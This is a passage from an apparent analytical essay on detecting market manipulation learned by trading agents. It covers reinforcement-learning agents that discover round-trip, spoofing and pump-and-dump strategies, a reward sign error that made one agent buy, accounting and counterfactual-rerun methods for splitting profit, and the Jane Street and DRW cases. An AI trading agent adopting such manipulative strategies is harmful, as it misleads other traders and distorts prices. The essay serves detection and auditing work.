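The first term is the gain from moving the price, and the second is the cost of trading quickly. For twenty purchases and one sale, T − n − 1 is zero, so A = 0.001 × 21 = 0.021 and B = 0.0003 × 420 = 0.126. As a gets smaller, a² shrinks faster than a^1.1, so a small enough round trip always makes money. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best size:

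a = (1.1A/2B)^(1/0.9) ≈ 0.070

At that size the gain is about 0.0011 and the cost about 0.0006, which leaves 0.0005.

Each purchase raises the price by about 0.000077, so after twenty purchases it is 0.00153 above where it started. The agent pays an average of 0.00075 above the starting price for 1.4 units. It then sells them all at 0.00111 above the starting price, because the temporary impact of one big sale lowers the sale price by 0.00042. The difference of 0.00036 per unit, times 1.4 units, gives the profit of about 0.0005. Under linear impact, the same orders would lose about 0.0005.

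A better plan is to buy about 0.18 a step for 18 steps and sell over the last three, which earns about 0.0010. This is the best plan with one buying speed and one selling speed. Tsaknaki and colleagues also searched numerically over plans in which every trade can have a different size, and found more profitable ones.

### What the agent earned

Tsaknaki and colleagues trained the agent with deep deterministic policy gradient, a method in which one neural network sets the size of each trade and another estimates the reward that will follow. The agent's only inputs were its holding, the time step and the price. Training ran for 500 episodes of 21 steps. By the end, the agent bought at each of the first 20 steps and sold everything at the last step to complete the round trip.

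They then tested it on 1,000 new runs at each of three levels of volatility, the highest taken from Microsoft's share price in April 2018. For comparison, they also tested two plans made with full knowledge of the market, and a trader who knew the form of the equations but had to estimate the numbers in them from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders. The table gives the average cash from a round trip, with standard deviations in brackets for the first three rows.

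| Method | High volatility (0.0168) | Medium (0.003) | Low (0.002) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best two-speed plan, market known | 0.0032 (0.1442) | 0.0014 (0.0257) | 0.0013 (0.0171) |
| Best plan from numerical search, market known | 0.0048 (0.2805) | 0.0025 (0.0501) | 0.0023 (0.0334) |
| Learning agent, 500 episodes | 0.0011 (0.0434) | 0.0005 (0.0077) | 0.0005 (0.0051) |
| Numbers estimated from 500 orders | −0.5942 | −0.2562 | −0.1071 |
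| Numbers estimated from 5,000 orders | −0.4082 | 0.0001 | 0.0013 |

At low and medium volatility, the agent made a statistically significant profit, about a fifth of what the best known plan made. It did far better than the trader who estimated the market from 500 orders. When that trader had 5,000 orders, it did worse than the agent at medium volatility but better at low volatility. At high volatility, even the plans made with full knowledge made no profit statistically distinguishable from zero over 1,000 runs.

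### A reward that favoured buying

The agent's decision to buy first probably had little to do with how prices responded. Buying v units at price S costs the price of the units plus the temporary impact, so the cash from one step is about −Sv − κv². In training, Tsaknaki and colleagues used +Sv − κv², which pays the agent the share price for every unit it buys. They point out that the trade with the highest immediate reward is then a purchase of size S/(2κ). When they flip the first sign in an appendix, which gives the real cash flow, the agent sells first.

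Selling first and buying back is just as profitable in this market as buying first, because sales lower the price as much as purchases raise it. So the sign error doesn't reduce the strategy's profit. But an agent that had learned how the market responds would have no reason to prefer either direction.

A bias remains even with the corrected sign, because the training method discounts reward by 1% for each step of delay. At a share price of 1, an agent trained this way values selling a unit now and buying it back twenty steps later at 0.18, which is hundreds of times the 0.0005 it could make by moving the price.

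The profit isn't conclusive either. According to the formula above, buying any constant amount below about 0.14 a step and selling at the end makes money on average. The standard deviations in the table imply that the agent bought about 0.05 a step, if its purchases were roughly equal. A habit of buying a little would therefore have been profitable, however the agent acquired it. The strongest evidence that the agent learned is that its trades got smaller during training, when the rules allowed up to 15 a step. At 15 a step it would have lost about 28 per round trip.

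Tsaknaki and colleagues show that a standard method, trained on modest data, can end up with a strategy that profits from price impact, but they don't show that the agent found it by exploiting the price response. A useful control would be to train the same agent with the same reward under linear impact, where every round trip loses money. If it still bought for twenty steps, the reward would be the cause of the buying.

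### How many test runs are needed

A profit of 0.0011 with a standard deviation of 0.0434 is hard to see. The standard error of an average over N runs is the standard deviation divided by √N, and the usual 5% test requires the average to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Solving for N gives

N = (1.96 × 0.0434/0.0011)² ≈ 6,000

This is six times the number of runs in the experiment, and it is probably too low. Volatility doesn't change the expected profit of a fixed series of orders, and the agent's estimated profit was near 0.0005 in both of the quieter markets. If that is also its true profit at high volatility, the test needs about 29,000 runs. Even then it would miss the profit about half the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it would require about twice as many runs.

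A developer who ran 1,000 noisy tests and found no significant profit would therefore have learned very little about whether the market was safe to train in. Removing the noise where possible is much better, because in this model a fixed list of orders earns exactly its expected profit in a single run without noise. An agent that reacts to the price may behave differently without noise, so the developer has to record its orders first and then replay them.

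Many simulators contain no impact formula to inspect, because the price moves only when other programs change their orders. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) uses one such simulator, a reduced version of the open-source ABIDES that lets agents interact with Nasdaq's complete historical order flow. In such a market the developer has to search for a profitable round trip, for example by training an agent solely to find one. Failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists, since a different search might succeed. The paper also concedes that it is hard to show that a simulated market is a good enough substitute for a real one.

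### Agents that found manipulation in other markets

Researchers have been looking for learned manipulation for about a decade. In *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) made spoofing, the posting of orders that a trader means to cancel, an available action and calculated when it was the best choice. Without fines, it often was. Raising the cost of a manipulative action from 1 to 4.53 eliminated spoofing as a best choice, but making its effect on the market uncertain did not. Because the researchers had supplied spoofing as an option, they could show when it pays but not whether an agent would discover it. According to Tsaknaki and colleagues, a genetic algorithm that Takanobu Mizuta used in 2020, which repeatedly selects and varies the most successful strategies, did arrive at a pump-and-dump pattern in an artificial market with trend followers.

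*Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026) gives a more elaborate example. One large institution trades against 20,000 small investors who tend to buy after the price has risen. A small neural network controls the institution and is trained by an evolutionary method that keeps the versions with the highest returns. Over 2,000 trading days, the trained institution goes through 8 to 11 cycles. It buys for about 26 days, pushes the price up for 38 by buying and selling simultaneously, sells gradually for 130 and waits for about 28. Its average return was 37.7%. Buying and holding lost 33.4%, and simple rules based on recent returns lost between 0.6% and 3.9%.

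This is better evidence of discovery than the agent that bought for twenty steps. In Zhou and colleagues' market, no single action makes up a whole cycle, and buying constantly would have lost money. Their original training included a bonus for completing cycles, but when they retrained the network on final return alone, it still produced 6 to 11 cycles and made more realized profit. Two features of the market helped the network. Simultaneous buying and selling pushes the price only upwards, and the small investors follow trends only half as strongly while the institution is selling. Removing either one alone barely changed the trained network's returns.

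The word "necessary" in the title is too strong. Zhou and colleagues reduced their market to a pair of equations and found that sustained cycles disappear when linear impact replaces square-root impact, but they didn't train an agent under linear impact. They also report that agents with too little capital for sustained cycles still made a profit, so the absence of cycles under linear impact doesn't show that profit would disappear too. They also contradict themselves, writing in the abstract that linear impact makes a market of small investors unconditionally stable and in the main text that it makes one unstable at moderate levels of herding.

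### Orders that never trade

Huberman and Stanzl's test covers only market orders, but most agents can also post and cancel limit orders. A canceled order adds no trades to the round trip, yet it can change what other traders do.

García Arenas (2025), in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, studies this case in work with Álvaro Cartea and Patrick Chang. Their market maker earns the spread but incurs a penalty that grows with the square of its shareholding. If it wants to sell shares, it can post a large buy order to make demand look high. Other traders expect the price to rise and hurry to buy. The market maker then cancels the large order and posts a small sell order, which is now more likely to be filled.

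In Nasdaq data for April 2023, the chance of a sell order being filled varied with the balance of buyers and sellers visible in the order book. An order to sell Apple shares at the best price had a 44% chance of being filled within five seconds when the book was heavy with sellers, and a 58% chance when it was heavy with buyers. For Cisco, the chances were 7% and 18%.

García Arenas derives conditions under which the most profitable strategy includes this sequence, even though the developer never supplied "manipulate" as an action. For all six stocks tested, the conditions held over some range of the market maker's aversion to holding shares. Manipulation became more frequent as that aversion weakened, because the large order might always be filled and leave the market maker holding shares. Sometimes the market maker prefers the order to be filled, since it can then sell the extra share quickly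 into the tilted book and earn the spread. García Arenas uses the word "spoofing" only for cases where the market maker prefers the large order to go unfilled.

These results concern the best possible strategy, so they apply to any algorithm good enough to find it, but they don't show how much training that takes. They also depend on the assumption that a large order posted to mislead has the same effect as an imbalance in the order book that arises naturally. The fill rates can't establish that, because a book may be full of buyers for a reason that also makes real purchases more likely.

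The test needs changing for agents like this one. In García Arenas's model, the asset's value follows a random path that no order affects, and the manipulator gains by trading sooner rather than at a better price, so a check on price impact would miss the manipulation. Allowing limit orders in the round trip isn't enough, because the gain may then come entirely from honestly providing liquidity. The developer has to find out how much of the gain depends on orders the agent cancels.

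### Gains outside the market and traders with news

A round trip can also lose money in the market and still pay, as John Mulheren's purchases of Gulf & Western allegedly did for Boesky and Icahn. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) simulates traders who gain from a financial benchmark, a published figure calculated from market prices that other contracts use to determine payments. Some traders followed simple rules, and others learned their strategies through deep reinforcement learning. The manipulator did worse in the market but gained significantly more from the benchmark. This market would pass a test that counted only the cash from buying and selling, so the developer also has to count the agent's external interests.

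Even a complete version of the test applies only to traders without private information. Kyle's market passes it, but an agent with private news might still gain there by bluffing, because it can recover what it loses on misleading trades when it trades on its news. Some AI speculators with private information learn to trade strategically. Running the test on an informed agent wouldn't show whether it gains by bluffing, because it expects to profit from a round trip whenever the price moves to reflect its news, whether or not it has misled anyone.

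## Splitting profit from trade records

A developer who has trained an agent already has a log of its orders and fills, and of the quotes at every moment. Using that log to split the agent's profit would take little work, because nobody would have to build a second market or guess at intentions. Economists have long used similar records to study real traders. Their methods separate spread earnings from gains on holdings quite well, but distortion profit can appear in either category.

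### The accounting identity

An agent's wealth is its cash plus its holding q valued at the midpoint m. Suppose the agent sells n shares at price p. Its cash rises by np and the value of its holding falls by nm, so its wealth changes by n(p − m). Between trades the cash stays the same, and wealth changes only when the midpoint does, by qΔm. Adding up every trade and every move of the midpoint gives

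profit = Σ n(p − m) + Σ qΔm

where n is negative for purchases. The first sum is the spread captured at each fill, and it is negative for an agent that pays the spread. The second is the gain on holdings.

For example, a market maker buys 100 shares at $9.95 when the midpoint is $10.00. The midpoint falls to $9.98, and the market maker sells at $10.03. It captured five cents a share on each trade, or $10 in all, and lost $2 because the midpoint fell while it held the shares. Its total profit is $8, which equals 100 shares times the eight-cent difference between its purchase and sale prices. This is an accounting identity, so it holds for every series of trades, whatever the trader's reasons.

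*Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (Spooner and Savani, 2018) uses this identity as the basic reward for a market-making agent and also tries versions that dampen gains on holdings. The agent trained on eight months of recorded order books for ten securities. Recorded orders don't react to the agent's trading, so neither sum could contain distortion profit, though either can in a simulator whose traders react.

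Some studies pair purchases with sales instead. *Intraday Forecasting Ability and Liquidity Provision of Institutional Traders* (2026) counts a profit or loss when a trader buys shares and later sells the same number, or the reverse. In one of its examples, a trader buys 50 shares at 90 and 300 at 91, then sells 150 at 90.5 the next day. Matching the sale to the earliest purchases gives a loss of 25, and matching it to the latest gives a loss of 75. The accounting identity avoids that choice, but it requires valuing the 200 unsold shares at a midpoint the trader may have influenced.

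### Realised spread

Researchers often have a record of every trade without knowing who made it. They can still apply the same arithmetic to one trade at a time, from the point of view of whoever supplied the liquidity. If a customer buys at p when the midpoint is m, and the midpoint some time later is m′, then

p − m = (p − m′) + (m′ − m)

The left side is the *effective half-spread*, the amount the customer paid above the midpoint. The first term on the right is the *realised half-spread*, what the seller has left after valuing the share at the later midpoint. The second term is the price impact. A customer who pays $10.05 when the midpoint is $10.00 pays an effective half-spread of five cents. If the midpoint then rises to $10.03, the seller keeps two of the five cents and loses the other three to price impact. Economists usually interpret those three cents as the cost of adverse selection.

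The answer depends on how long one waits to measure m′. US rules on reporting execution quality long used five minutes, but a high-frequency trader may have closed its position within a second.

With a single trader's records, researchers can follow each position for as long as it lasts. Menkveld (2013), in *High frequency trading and the new market makers*, did this for a large high-frequency trader that operated on two exchanges. In four out of five of its trades, someone else had accepted its quote. An earlier version of the paper reports that the trader traded each Dutch index stock 1,397 times a day and made €0.88 per trade. It earned €1.55 from the spread after fees and lost €0.68 on its positions (the figures are rounded). That loss combines a gain of €0.45 per trade on positions lasting less than five seconds with a loss of €1.13 on longer ones.

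So this trader made its money by providing liquidity, and its losses on longer positions are what one would expect from adverse selection. The €0.45 short-term gain is harder to interpret. It may come from reading order flow faster than anyone else. But the trader took part in 64.4% of all trades on the smaller exchange, so its own quotes must often have set the midpoint there, which could in principle explain some of the gain. Nothing in the paper suggests manipulation, but the split has no separate category for profit from it.

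### An order that fools the split

In a hypothetical market, the midpoint is $100.00 and the ask is $100.05. The agent owns no shares. It displays a large buy order that it means to cancel. Other traders read the order as demand and raise their quotes by four cents. The agent then sells 100 borrowed shares at the new ask of $100.09 and cancels the buy order. The midpoint falls back to $100.00.

| | With the displayed order | Without it |
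|---|---|---|
| Midpoint at the sale | $100.04 | $100.00 |
| Sale price | $100.09 | $100.05 |
| Spread captured | $5 | $5 |
| Gain on holdings | $4 | $0 |
| Profit | $9 | $5 |

The $4 is distortion profit, because the agent knew only that it was about to cancel its own order. But the split counts it as information profit, because the log shows the agent selling just before the price dropped, as a trader with bad news would have.

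By the other method, the buyer paid an effective half-spread of five cents and the agent realised nine, so the price impact was minus four cents. Price impact is usually positive for market makers. An agent deserves a closer look if its sales repeatedly show negative impact shortly after it displays large buy orders and shortly before it cancels them.

That is only a reason for suspicion, because the log records the sequence of events, not their causes. A burst of real buying may have raised the midpoint at the same moment and then faded, in which case the agent would have made $9 anyway. Rerunning the market without a response to the displayed order would show whether the profit depended on that response.

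Distortion profit can also be counted as spread. In García Arenas's model of a market maker that posts misleading orders, the false order makes a sale more likely without changing the asset's value. If the agent sells at $100.05 and the midpoint never moves, the split counts the $5 profit as ordinary spread, even if nobody would have bought without the false order. A developer who rewarded only the spread would still reward this profit.

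### Removing the trader's own impact

Valuing a holding at the midpoint overstates the profit of anyone who has just bought a lot of shares. Suppose every 1,000 shares bought raise the midpoint by one cent, and each order trades halfway between the old midpoint and the new one. A fund buys 10,000 shares in ten orders. The midpoint rises from $10.00 to $10.10 and the fund pays an average of $10.05, so it shows a paper profit of $500 that comes entirely from its own buying.

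Kevin Webster, who has worked on this problem with Petter Kolm, discussed it in a talk at Imperial College London. Webster used a model by Anna Obizhaeva and Jiang Wang in which impact fades over time, and showed that the artificial profit never lasts. It shrinks slowly if the trader waits and disappears if the trader sells. Kolm and Webster's remedy is to subtract the trader's own impact before valuing the holding. Write the midpoint as

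m = S + I

where S is where the midpoint would have been without the trader's orders and I is the trader's impact. *Stochastic portfolio theory with price impact* (2025) uses the terms accounting wealth for a holding valued at the observed price and fundamental wealth for one valued at S. The two differ by qI. If the fund's impact halves every hour and no news arrives, the figures are:

| | Midpoint | Profit at the midpoint | Profit at S |
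|---|---|---|---|
| Just after buying | $10.10 | $500 | −$500 |
| An hour later | $10.05 | $0 | −$500 |
| The next day | $10.00 | −$500 | −$500 |

The adjusted figure shows at once the loss that the ordinary one reaches a day later.

Webster's talk builds on *A proposal for impact-adjusted valuation* (Caccioli, Bouchaud and Farmer, 2012), which instead values a holding at the average price the trader could expect from selling all of it. If the fund sold immediately in ten equal orders, it would push the midpoint back down to $10.00 and receive an average of $10.05 a share, for a profit of zero. The paper addresses a risk for funds that borrow. When a fund buys shares with borrowed money, its buying raises the value of its assets, so its debt looks smaller relative to them than it really is. The fund may discover this only when it tries to sell. For a trading agent, either adjustment removes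 most or all of the reward for pushing up the midpoint just before a training run ends.

Putting S + I into the accounting identity, and valuing anything left at the end at S, splits profit into three parts:

profit = Σ n(p − m) + Σ nI + Σ qΔS

The new middle sum is what the trader gained or lost because its earlier orders moved the prices of its later trades. It is usually negative, because someone building a holding keeps buying at prices they have already pushed up. It is positive only if the trader mostly sold at prices it had raised or bought at prices it had lowered. In the example with the displayed order, the three parts come out correctly as $5, $4 and nothing. When Mani made $2,000 on NetSuite without any news, the parts were roughly −$1,000, $3,000 and nothing. Under the two-part split, the $3,000 would have counted as foresight.

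The middle sum misses some costs of impact. Kyle's informed trader loses half the value of the news to impact, as *Liquidity-Based Audit of Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (2026) confirms. But the trader trades only once, so the cost is in the price of that trade and the middle sum is zero.

All of this requires knowing I, which trade records don't contain. *Convex Modeling of Price Cross-Impact over Time* (2026) subtracts impact and spread costs from the gains on a futures strategy's positions, but states that impact cost "cannot be measured directly". It simulates the costs with an estimated model and then includes that same model among those it tests, which it describes as a standard limitation.

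The estimate depends heavily on the assumed relationship between trade size and price impact. In *Ponzi Funds* (2024), a study of funds whose purchases inflate their own returns, impact grows roughly with the square root of trade size. For a share with daily volatility of 2%, and with the model's constant set to one, buying 1% of a day's volume moves the price by 0.2% and buying 4% moves it by 0.4%. Scaling the first figure linearly would give 0.8% for the second, so a developer who wrongly assumed linear impact could subtract twice as much as they should.

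News is another source of error. A trader with good information buys before the price rises, and a model fitted to those records may count the rise as the impact of the trader's own buying. The adjustment would then remove profit that came from information.

Models like Obizhaeva and Wang's calculate impact from trades. The false buy order was displayed but never traded, so such a model sets its impact to zero, and the $4 is again attributed to foresight. To detect that impact, the developer also needs a model of how others respond to displayed and canceled orders.

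### Looking for deliberate losses

In *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation*, Shaun Ledgerwood and Paul Carpenter define manipulation as intentionally losing money on anomalous trades that set a price, to gain on other positions whose value depends on that price. They call the losing trades the "trigger," the other positions the "target," and the price that links them the "nexus."

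*Losing Money to Increase Profits* explains the idea with condominiums. Similar units sell for about $500,000, and a website publishes the average of recent sales. An owner sells one unit for $100,000, which lowers the average to $480,000. Other sellers price their units at the average, and the owner buys 25 of them. The owner lost $400,000 on the sale (the trigger) and saved $500,000 on the purchases (the target), for a net gain of $100,000. With 20 purchases, the scheme would have broken even. In general, it is profitable when the size of the target times the change in price is larger than the loss on the trigger.

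The owner didn't need market power. Anyone asking $700,000 would lose the buyer to a cheaper seller, but nobody competes to sell at $100,000. Ledgerwood and Carpenter conclude that a small trader who is willing to lose money can move a price. They measure the loss against the best alternative the trader passed up, so a trade can make an accounting profit and still count as a loss.

Their clearest real case involves the hedge fund Amaranth. In 2006 its trader Brian Hunter bought natural gas futures and then sold them at a loss during the half hour that determined the settlement price. The fund also held large positions in swaps and options that gained value when the settlement price fell. A judge at the US energy regulator found against Hunter, but an appeals court later ruled that the regulator had no authority over futures trading.

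A developer can run this test on an agent's log by applying the accounting identity to each market separately and looking for a loss in one market alongside a gain in another. But many honest traders produce the same pattern. A hedge is supposed to lose money when the position it protects makes money, and someone who needs cash today may knowingly sell too cheaply. The definition therefore requires the losing trades to be anomalous. Ledgerwood and Carpenter regard hedging as legitimate when the positions that gain are no larger than the hedge. They admit that intent is very hard to prove from trading data alone, since a trader can nearly always name some information that would have made the trades sensible. The log may also omit the target, if it is one of the owner's other investments.

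The test can also miss some manipulation. The agent that sold at $100.09 lost nothing on its false order, because the order never traded. Ledgerwood and Carpenter recognise that outright fraud costs the manipulator nothing, and say that its victims bear the loss. The test is therefore better at finding schemes like Mulheren's alleged purchases for Boesky than spoofing.

### Jane Street and the Bank Nifty index

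In July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused the American trading firm Jane Street of a scheme that closely fits Ledgerwood and Carpenter's definition. *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap* (Kansal, 2025) reports that SEBI's interim order covered four companies in the group and 18 days between January 2023 and March 2025, each a day when options on a share index expired. Most of the case concerns Bank Nifty, an index of twelve bank shares. A call option on the index gains value when the index rises, and a put option gains value when it falls.

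SEBI's main example is 17 January 2024. Mondaq's *SEBI update* describes Jane Street buying bank shares and futures from 9:15 to 11:47 a.m., which SEBI says inflated the index. Meanwhile, the firm bought puts and sold calls. The higher index had made the puts cheaper and the calls more expensive. Later the firm sold the shares and futures, the index fell, and the options paid off. The table gives the amounts in billions of rupees, from Punjab Kesari's *Jane Street Group penalised of over Rs 4000 crore by SEBI*.

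| Leg | Size | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shares and futures | 43.7 bought, 53.7 sold | −0.62 |
| Index options that gain from a fall | 321.2 | +7.35 |

The shares and futures are the alleged trigger, the index is the nexus and the options are the target. The gain was about twelve times the loss. Hedging doesn't explain these numbers well, because the morning's purchases were only about a seventh the size of the options position they would have been hedging.

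SEBI found this pattern on 15 of the 18 days and heavy trading near the close on the other three, according to SCC Online's *SEBI restrains JS Group from accessing securities market; prohibits buying/selling/dealing in Securities*. India's National Stock Exchange sent the firm a cautionary letter in February 2025, and SEBI says the firm again traded heavily near the close on three days that May, despite the warning.

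The two-year totals are weaker evidence. Moneylife reports a profit of 443.6 billion rupees on index options, and losses of 72.1 billion on stock futures, 1.9 billion on index futures and 2.9 billion on shares. A firm that bought underpriced options and paid to hedge them could show the same pattern of profit and loss. SEBI alleges unlawful gains of only 48.4 billion rupees, about 13% of the net profit.

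Even for 17 January, the records don't show how much of the options profit came from moving the index. HDFC Bank, the largest company in the index, had reported its results the evening before, and its shares fell by about 8% on the 17th. Jane Street may have expected the index to keep falling. The 7.35 billion combines information profit from the part of the fall that would have happened anyway with distortion profit from any part that the firm's own trading caused.

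Jane Street denies manipulation. Its lawyer, Darius Khambata, told the Securities Appellate Tribunal that the bank shares moved regardless of its trading and rose when the firm sold, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). A rise during the sales doesn't show that they had no effect. If Jane Street's sales lowered a share price by five rupees while other people's purchases raised it by eight, the price would have risen by three even though the sales held it down. SEBI's evidence has the same weakness, since a price that fell while the firm was selling might have fallen anyway. The firm also says that surveillance reports by the exchange and the regulator found no evidence of manipulation, according to Kochuveedan's *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (2026).

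By late October 2026 the tribunal had still not ruled on whether Jane Street manipulated the index. The immediate dispute was over Jane Street's request for order logs with counterparties, times, prices and quantities. The tribunal reserved its decision on that request on 21 October, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). SEBI replied that it had already handed over what it relied on, and that the counterparties' identities were irrelevant because it didn't allege collusion. SEBI had lifted its trading ban after the firm deposited the 48.4 billion rupees, about $503 million, but as of early October the firm had not resumed trading in India.

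SEBI is probably right that names would add little. The times and prices of other people's orders matter more, because they would show whether others raised their quotes in the seconds after Jane Street bought, which one firm's own trades can't show. Full logs still wouldn't show how the index would have moved without the firm, but they would allow a much better estimate.

### CFTC v. Wilson

A federal court in New York decided *CFTC v. Wilson* in November 2018, and the outcome depended on what the correct price was. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) had sued Donald Wilson and DRW, the trading firm he founded, over a futures version of an interest-rate swap. In such a swap, one side pays a fixed rate of interest and the other pays a rate that changes with the market. DRW held contracts to pay the fixed rate, and these contracts became more valuable whenever the fixed rate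 on new ones rose.

The exchange set a settlement rate each day, and one side of the contract paid the other in cash according to how the rate had changed. Hardly anyone traded the contract, so the exchange based the rate on bids posted during a short window each afternoon, if there were any. On more than a hundred days in 2011, DRW posted bids in that window at rates above those in the ordinary swap market, and nobody accepted them. The settlement rate rose, and the CFTC estimated that DRW gained at least $20 million.

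DRW said that the contract was worth more than an ordinary swap because of the daily cash payments. Suppose rates rise and DRW receives $100, which it can invest at 4% to earn $4 a year. If rates fall instead, DRW pays $100, which it can borrow at 2% for $2 a year. On average, the two payments cancel out and the interest leaves DRW $1 a year ahead. A buyer should therefore accept a higher fixed rate than on an ordinary swap, and the exchange's usual method did not account for this.

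The accounting identity classifies the whole $20 million as gains on holdings, because no bid was filled and DRW therefore captured no spread. Under Ledgerwood and Carpenter's test, DRW's contracts are the target and the settlement rate is the nexus, but there is no loss. If someone had accepted a bid, DRW would have overpaid if the ordinary swap rate was the right benchmark, and underpaid if its own calculation was right.

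Judge Richard Sullivan ruled for DRW after a trial. The CFTC hadn't proved that the settlement rate was artificial, and Sullivan accepted that DRW had been willing to trade at the rates it bid. He could not have decided the case from the records of the bids and the settlement rate, because both sides could explain them. He also needed an argument about how to value the contract.

The ruling poses a problem for any attempt to identify distortion profit by measuring impact. DRW's bids raised the settlement rate and DRW profited from the rise, so a perfect estimate of its impact would attribute much of the $20 million to its own orders. But if the contract had been too cheap, those orders misled nobody about its value. A developer who deducted everything an agent earned through its own impact would deduct that profit too, even if DRW was right about the price.

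## Splitting profit by rerunning the market

In a simulator, a developer can rerun a trading day to see what would have happened without a trading agent's influence, which nobody can do in a real market. In the first run, other traders react to the agent's orders as usual. In the second, the agent's orders still trade, but everyone else behaves as if those orders didn't exist. The *response gain* is the agent's profit in the first run minus its profit in the second.

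For the agent that displayed a false buy order, the response gain is $4 of its $9 profit. Mani made $2,000 on NetSuite but would have lost $1,000 if the quotes hadn't moved, so the response gain is $3,000, more than the profit itself.

For Kyle's informed trader, the response gain is negative. When the news is worth $2 a share, the trader makes $1,000 but would have made $2,000 if the market makers hadn't raised the price, so the response gain is −$1,000.

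These figures assume that the trader places the same orders in both runs. If Kyle's trader could choose again with the price frozen, every extra share would earn another $2, so the trader would buy as many as possible. The difference in profit would then reflect both the price response and the change in strategy.

Replaying the recorded orders avoids this problem, but the developer has to decide what counts as the same order. The agent that placed the false order sold at $100.09. In the second run the best ask is $100.05 and nobody will pay $100.09, so an exact replay sells nothing and gives a response gain of $9. To get a response gain of $4, the developer has to record the order as "sell at the best ask".

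### Three different comparisons

The second run can be changed by freezing other traders' responses, deleting an order or substituting an honest trader, and each change measures something different. For Kyle's trader, the results are −$1,000, $1,000 and zero, respectively.

Freezing the responses shows how much the agent gained or lost because others reacted. *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to neural networks that generate artificial order flow. It inserts a series of 100 purchases or sales and runs each simulation twice. In the "blind" run, the simulated exchange fills the inserted orders, but the network receives no sign of them. The price still moves slightly, because purchases use up the shares on offer. Any further movement in the normal run comes from the network's response. Across five networks and five stocks, the peak price movement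 was always at least three times as large in the normal run as in the blind run, and in 16 of the 25 cases it was more than ten times as large.

Deleting an order shows what that order contributed, including anything it earned by trading. Kyle's trader places only one order, so deleting it removes the entire $1,000. But deleting orders one at a time can miss their combined effect. If an agent displays two false buy orders and either alone would make others raise their quotes, deleting one changes nothing, but deleting both removes the gain.

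Linna, Baltakys and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Deep Limit Order Book Forecasting for Scenario-Conditioned Market Impact Modeling*, add an order message instead of deleting one and compare a trained network's price forecasts before and after. The predicted effects matched the direction of historical outcomes in 97.2% of the scenarios where a direction was expected. But those outcomes followed orders from real traders, who often placed them because they expected the price to move. The agreement therefore doesn't show what an order placed to mislead would do.

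The third comparison replaces the agent with an honest trader who has the same information and aims. Kyle's trader is already honest, so the difference is zero. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) ran a programmed spoofer in a market of about 1,000 simulated traders, both with its misleading orders and in an "honest" mode without them. Spoofing was profitable. It hurt the ten fast traders who predicted prices from the order book but helped the others, presumably because the fast traders had been exploiting them.

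Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) give figures for a similar comparison in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*. Their trader buys one unit of an asset when it is cheap relative to its long-run average value, waits, and sells at a higher price. In the manipulative version, the trader displays a large false buy order while waiting. The table gives the trader's average profit across several market settings.

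| Other traders in the market | Profit with false orders | Profit without them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 206.1 | 201.8 | 4.3 |
| 65 | 50.5 | 46.3 | 4.2 |

The false orders added only about 2% of the profit in the smaller market and 8% in the larger one. Most of the profit came from buying at low prices in a market where prices tend to return to their average. A developer who treated all of the spoofer's profit here as distortion profit would greatly overstate how much the false orders earned.

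An honest benchmark is often closest to what a developer wants to know, but someone has to decide what the honest trader would do. Without news, an honest Mani might not trade at all, and the difference would then be $2,000 instead of the $3,000 found by freezing the quotes. If an honest Mani would have bought shares as an investment, the difference would change again.

### Direct and indirect effects

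Statisticians study a general version of this problem. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which also affects their recovery. The total effect of the drug includes whatever the extra aspirin does. The direct effect is what the drug would do if patients took only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. The indirect effect is what the extra aspirin would do if patients took it without the drug.

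Pearl also applies these ideas to business. A firm deciding whether to hide a decision from a competitor needs to know the decision's direct effect, which excludes the competitor's reaction. If the firm is instead considering a bluff, making the competitor believe it has made a decision when it hasn't, it needs to know the indirect effect.

In a market, the agent's orders correspond to the drug and other traders' responses to the aspirin. The total effect of the informed trader's purchase is $1,000 and the direct effect is $2,000. The indirect effect is zero, because if market makers raise the price in response to a purchase that never happened, the trader owns no shares and gains or loses nothing. The direct and indirect effects therefore add up to $2,000, twice the total effect.

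They don't add up because the higher price costs the trader money only if the trader also makes the purchase. The response gain includes this combined effect, so the $1,000 splits into $2,000 and −$1,000.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) splits the total effect of an action differently. The method first measures the effect the action has only through changing other agents' later actions, then attributes the rest to its effect on the environment. In one simulated hospital case, a patient's treatment failed, but a different treatment would have given the patient an 82% chance of recovery. The paper attributes 45.6% of this effect to the later decisions of the clinician and an AI assistant, and 54.4% to the patient's condition. In Kyle's example, the method would attribute the whole $1,000 to the purchase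 and none to the market makers' response.

Both splits add up to the right total, so the totals give no reason to prefer either. The response gain is practical for a trading agent because it shows how much the agent would have made if nobody had drawn conclusions from its orders. Some training objectives use the same idea by cutting a causal path, so that the agent gets no reward for effects along it. Triantafyllou and colleagues' method can also divide the effect of the responses among individual agents, so a developer could use it to find out which simulated traders an agent is exploiting.

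*Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (2021) uses "direct" and "indirect" differently. There, "direct" means an action's effect on the person who takes it and "indirect" means its effect on everyone else, so the $2,000 and the −$1,000 would both be part of the direct effect.

### Why a positive response gain doesn't prove manipulation

Kyle's informed trader has a negative response gain, and Mani and the spoofer have positive ones. These examples don't establish that a developer could find manipulators from the sign alone, though such a test would be convenient because it wouldn't require knowing the asset's true value or the agent's intentions.

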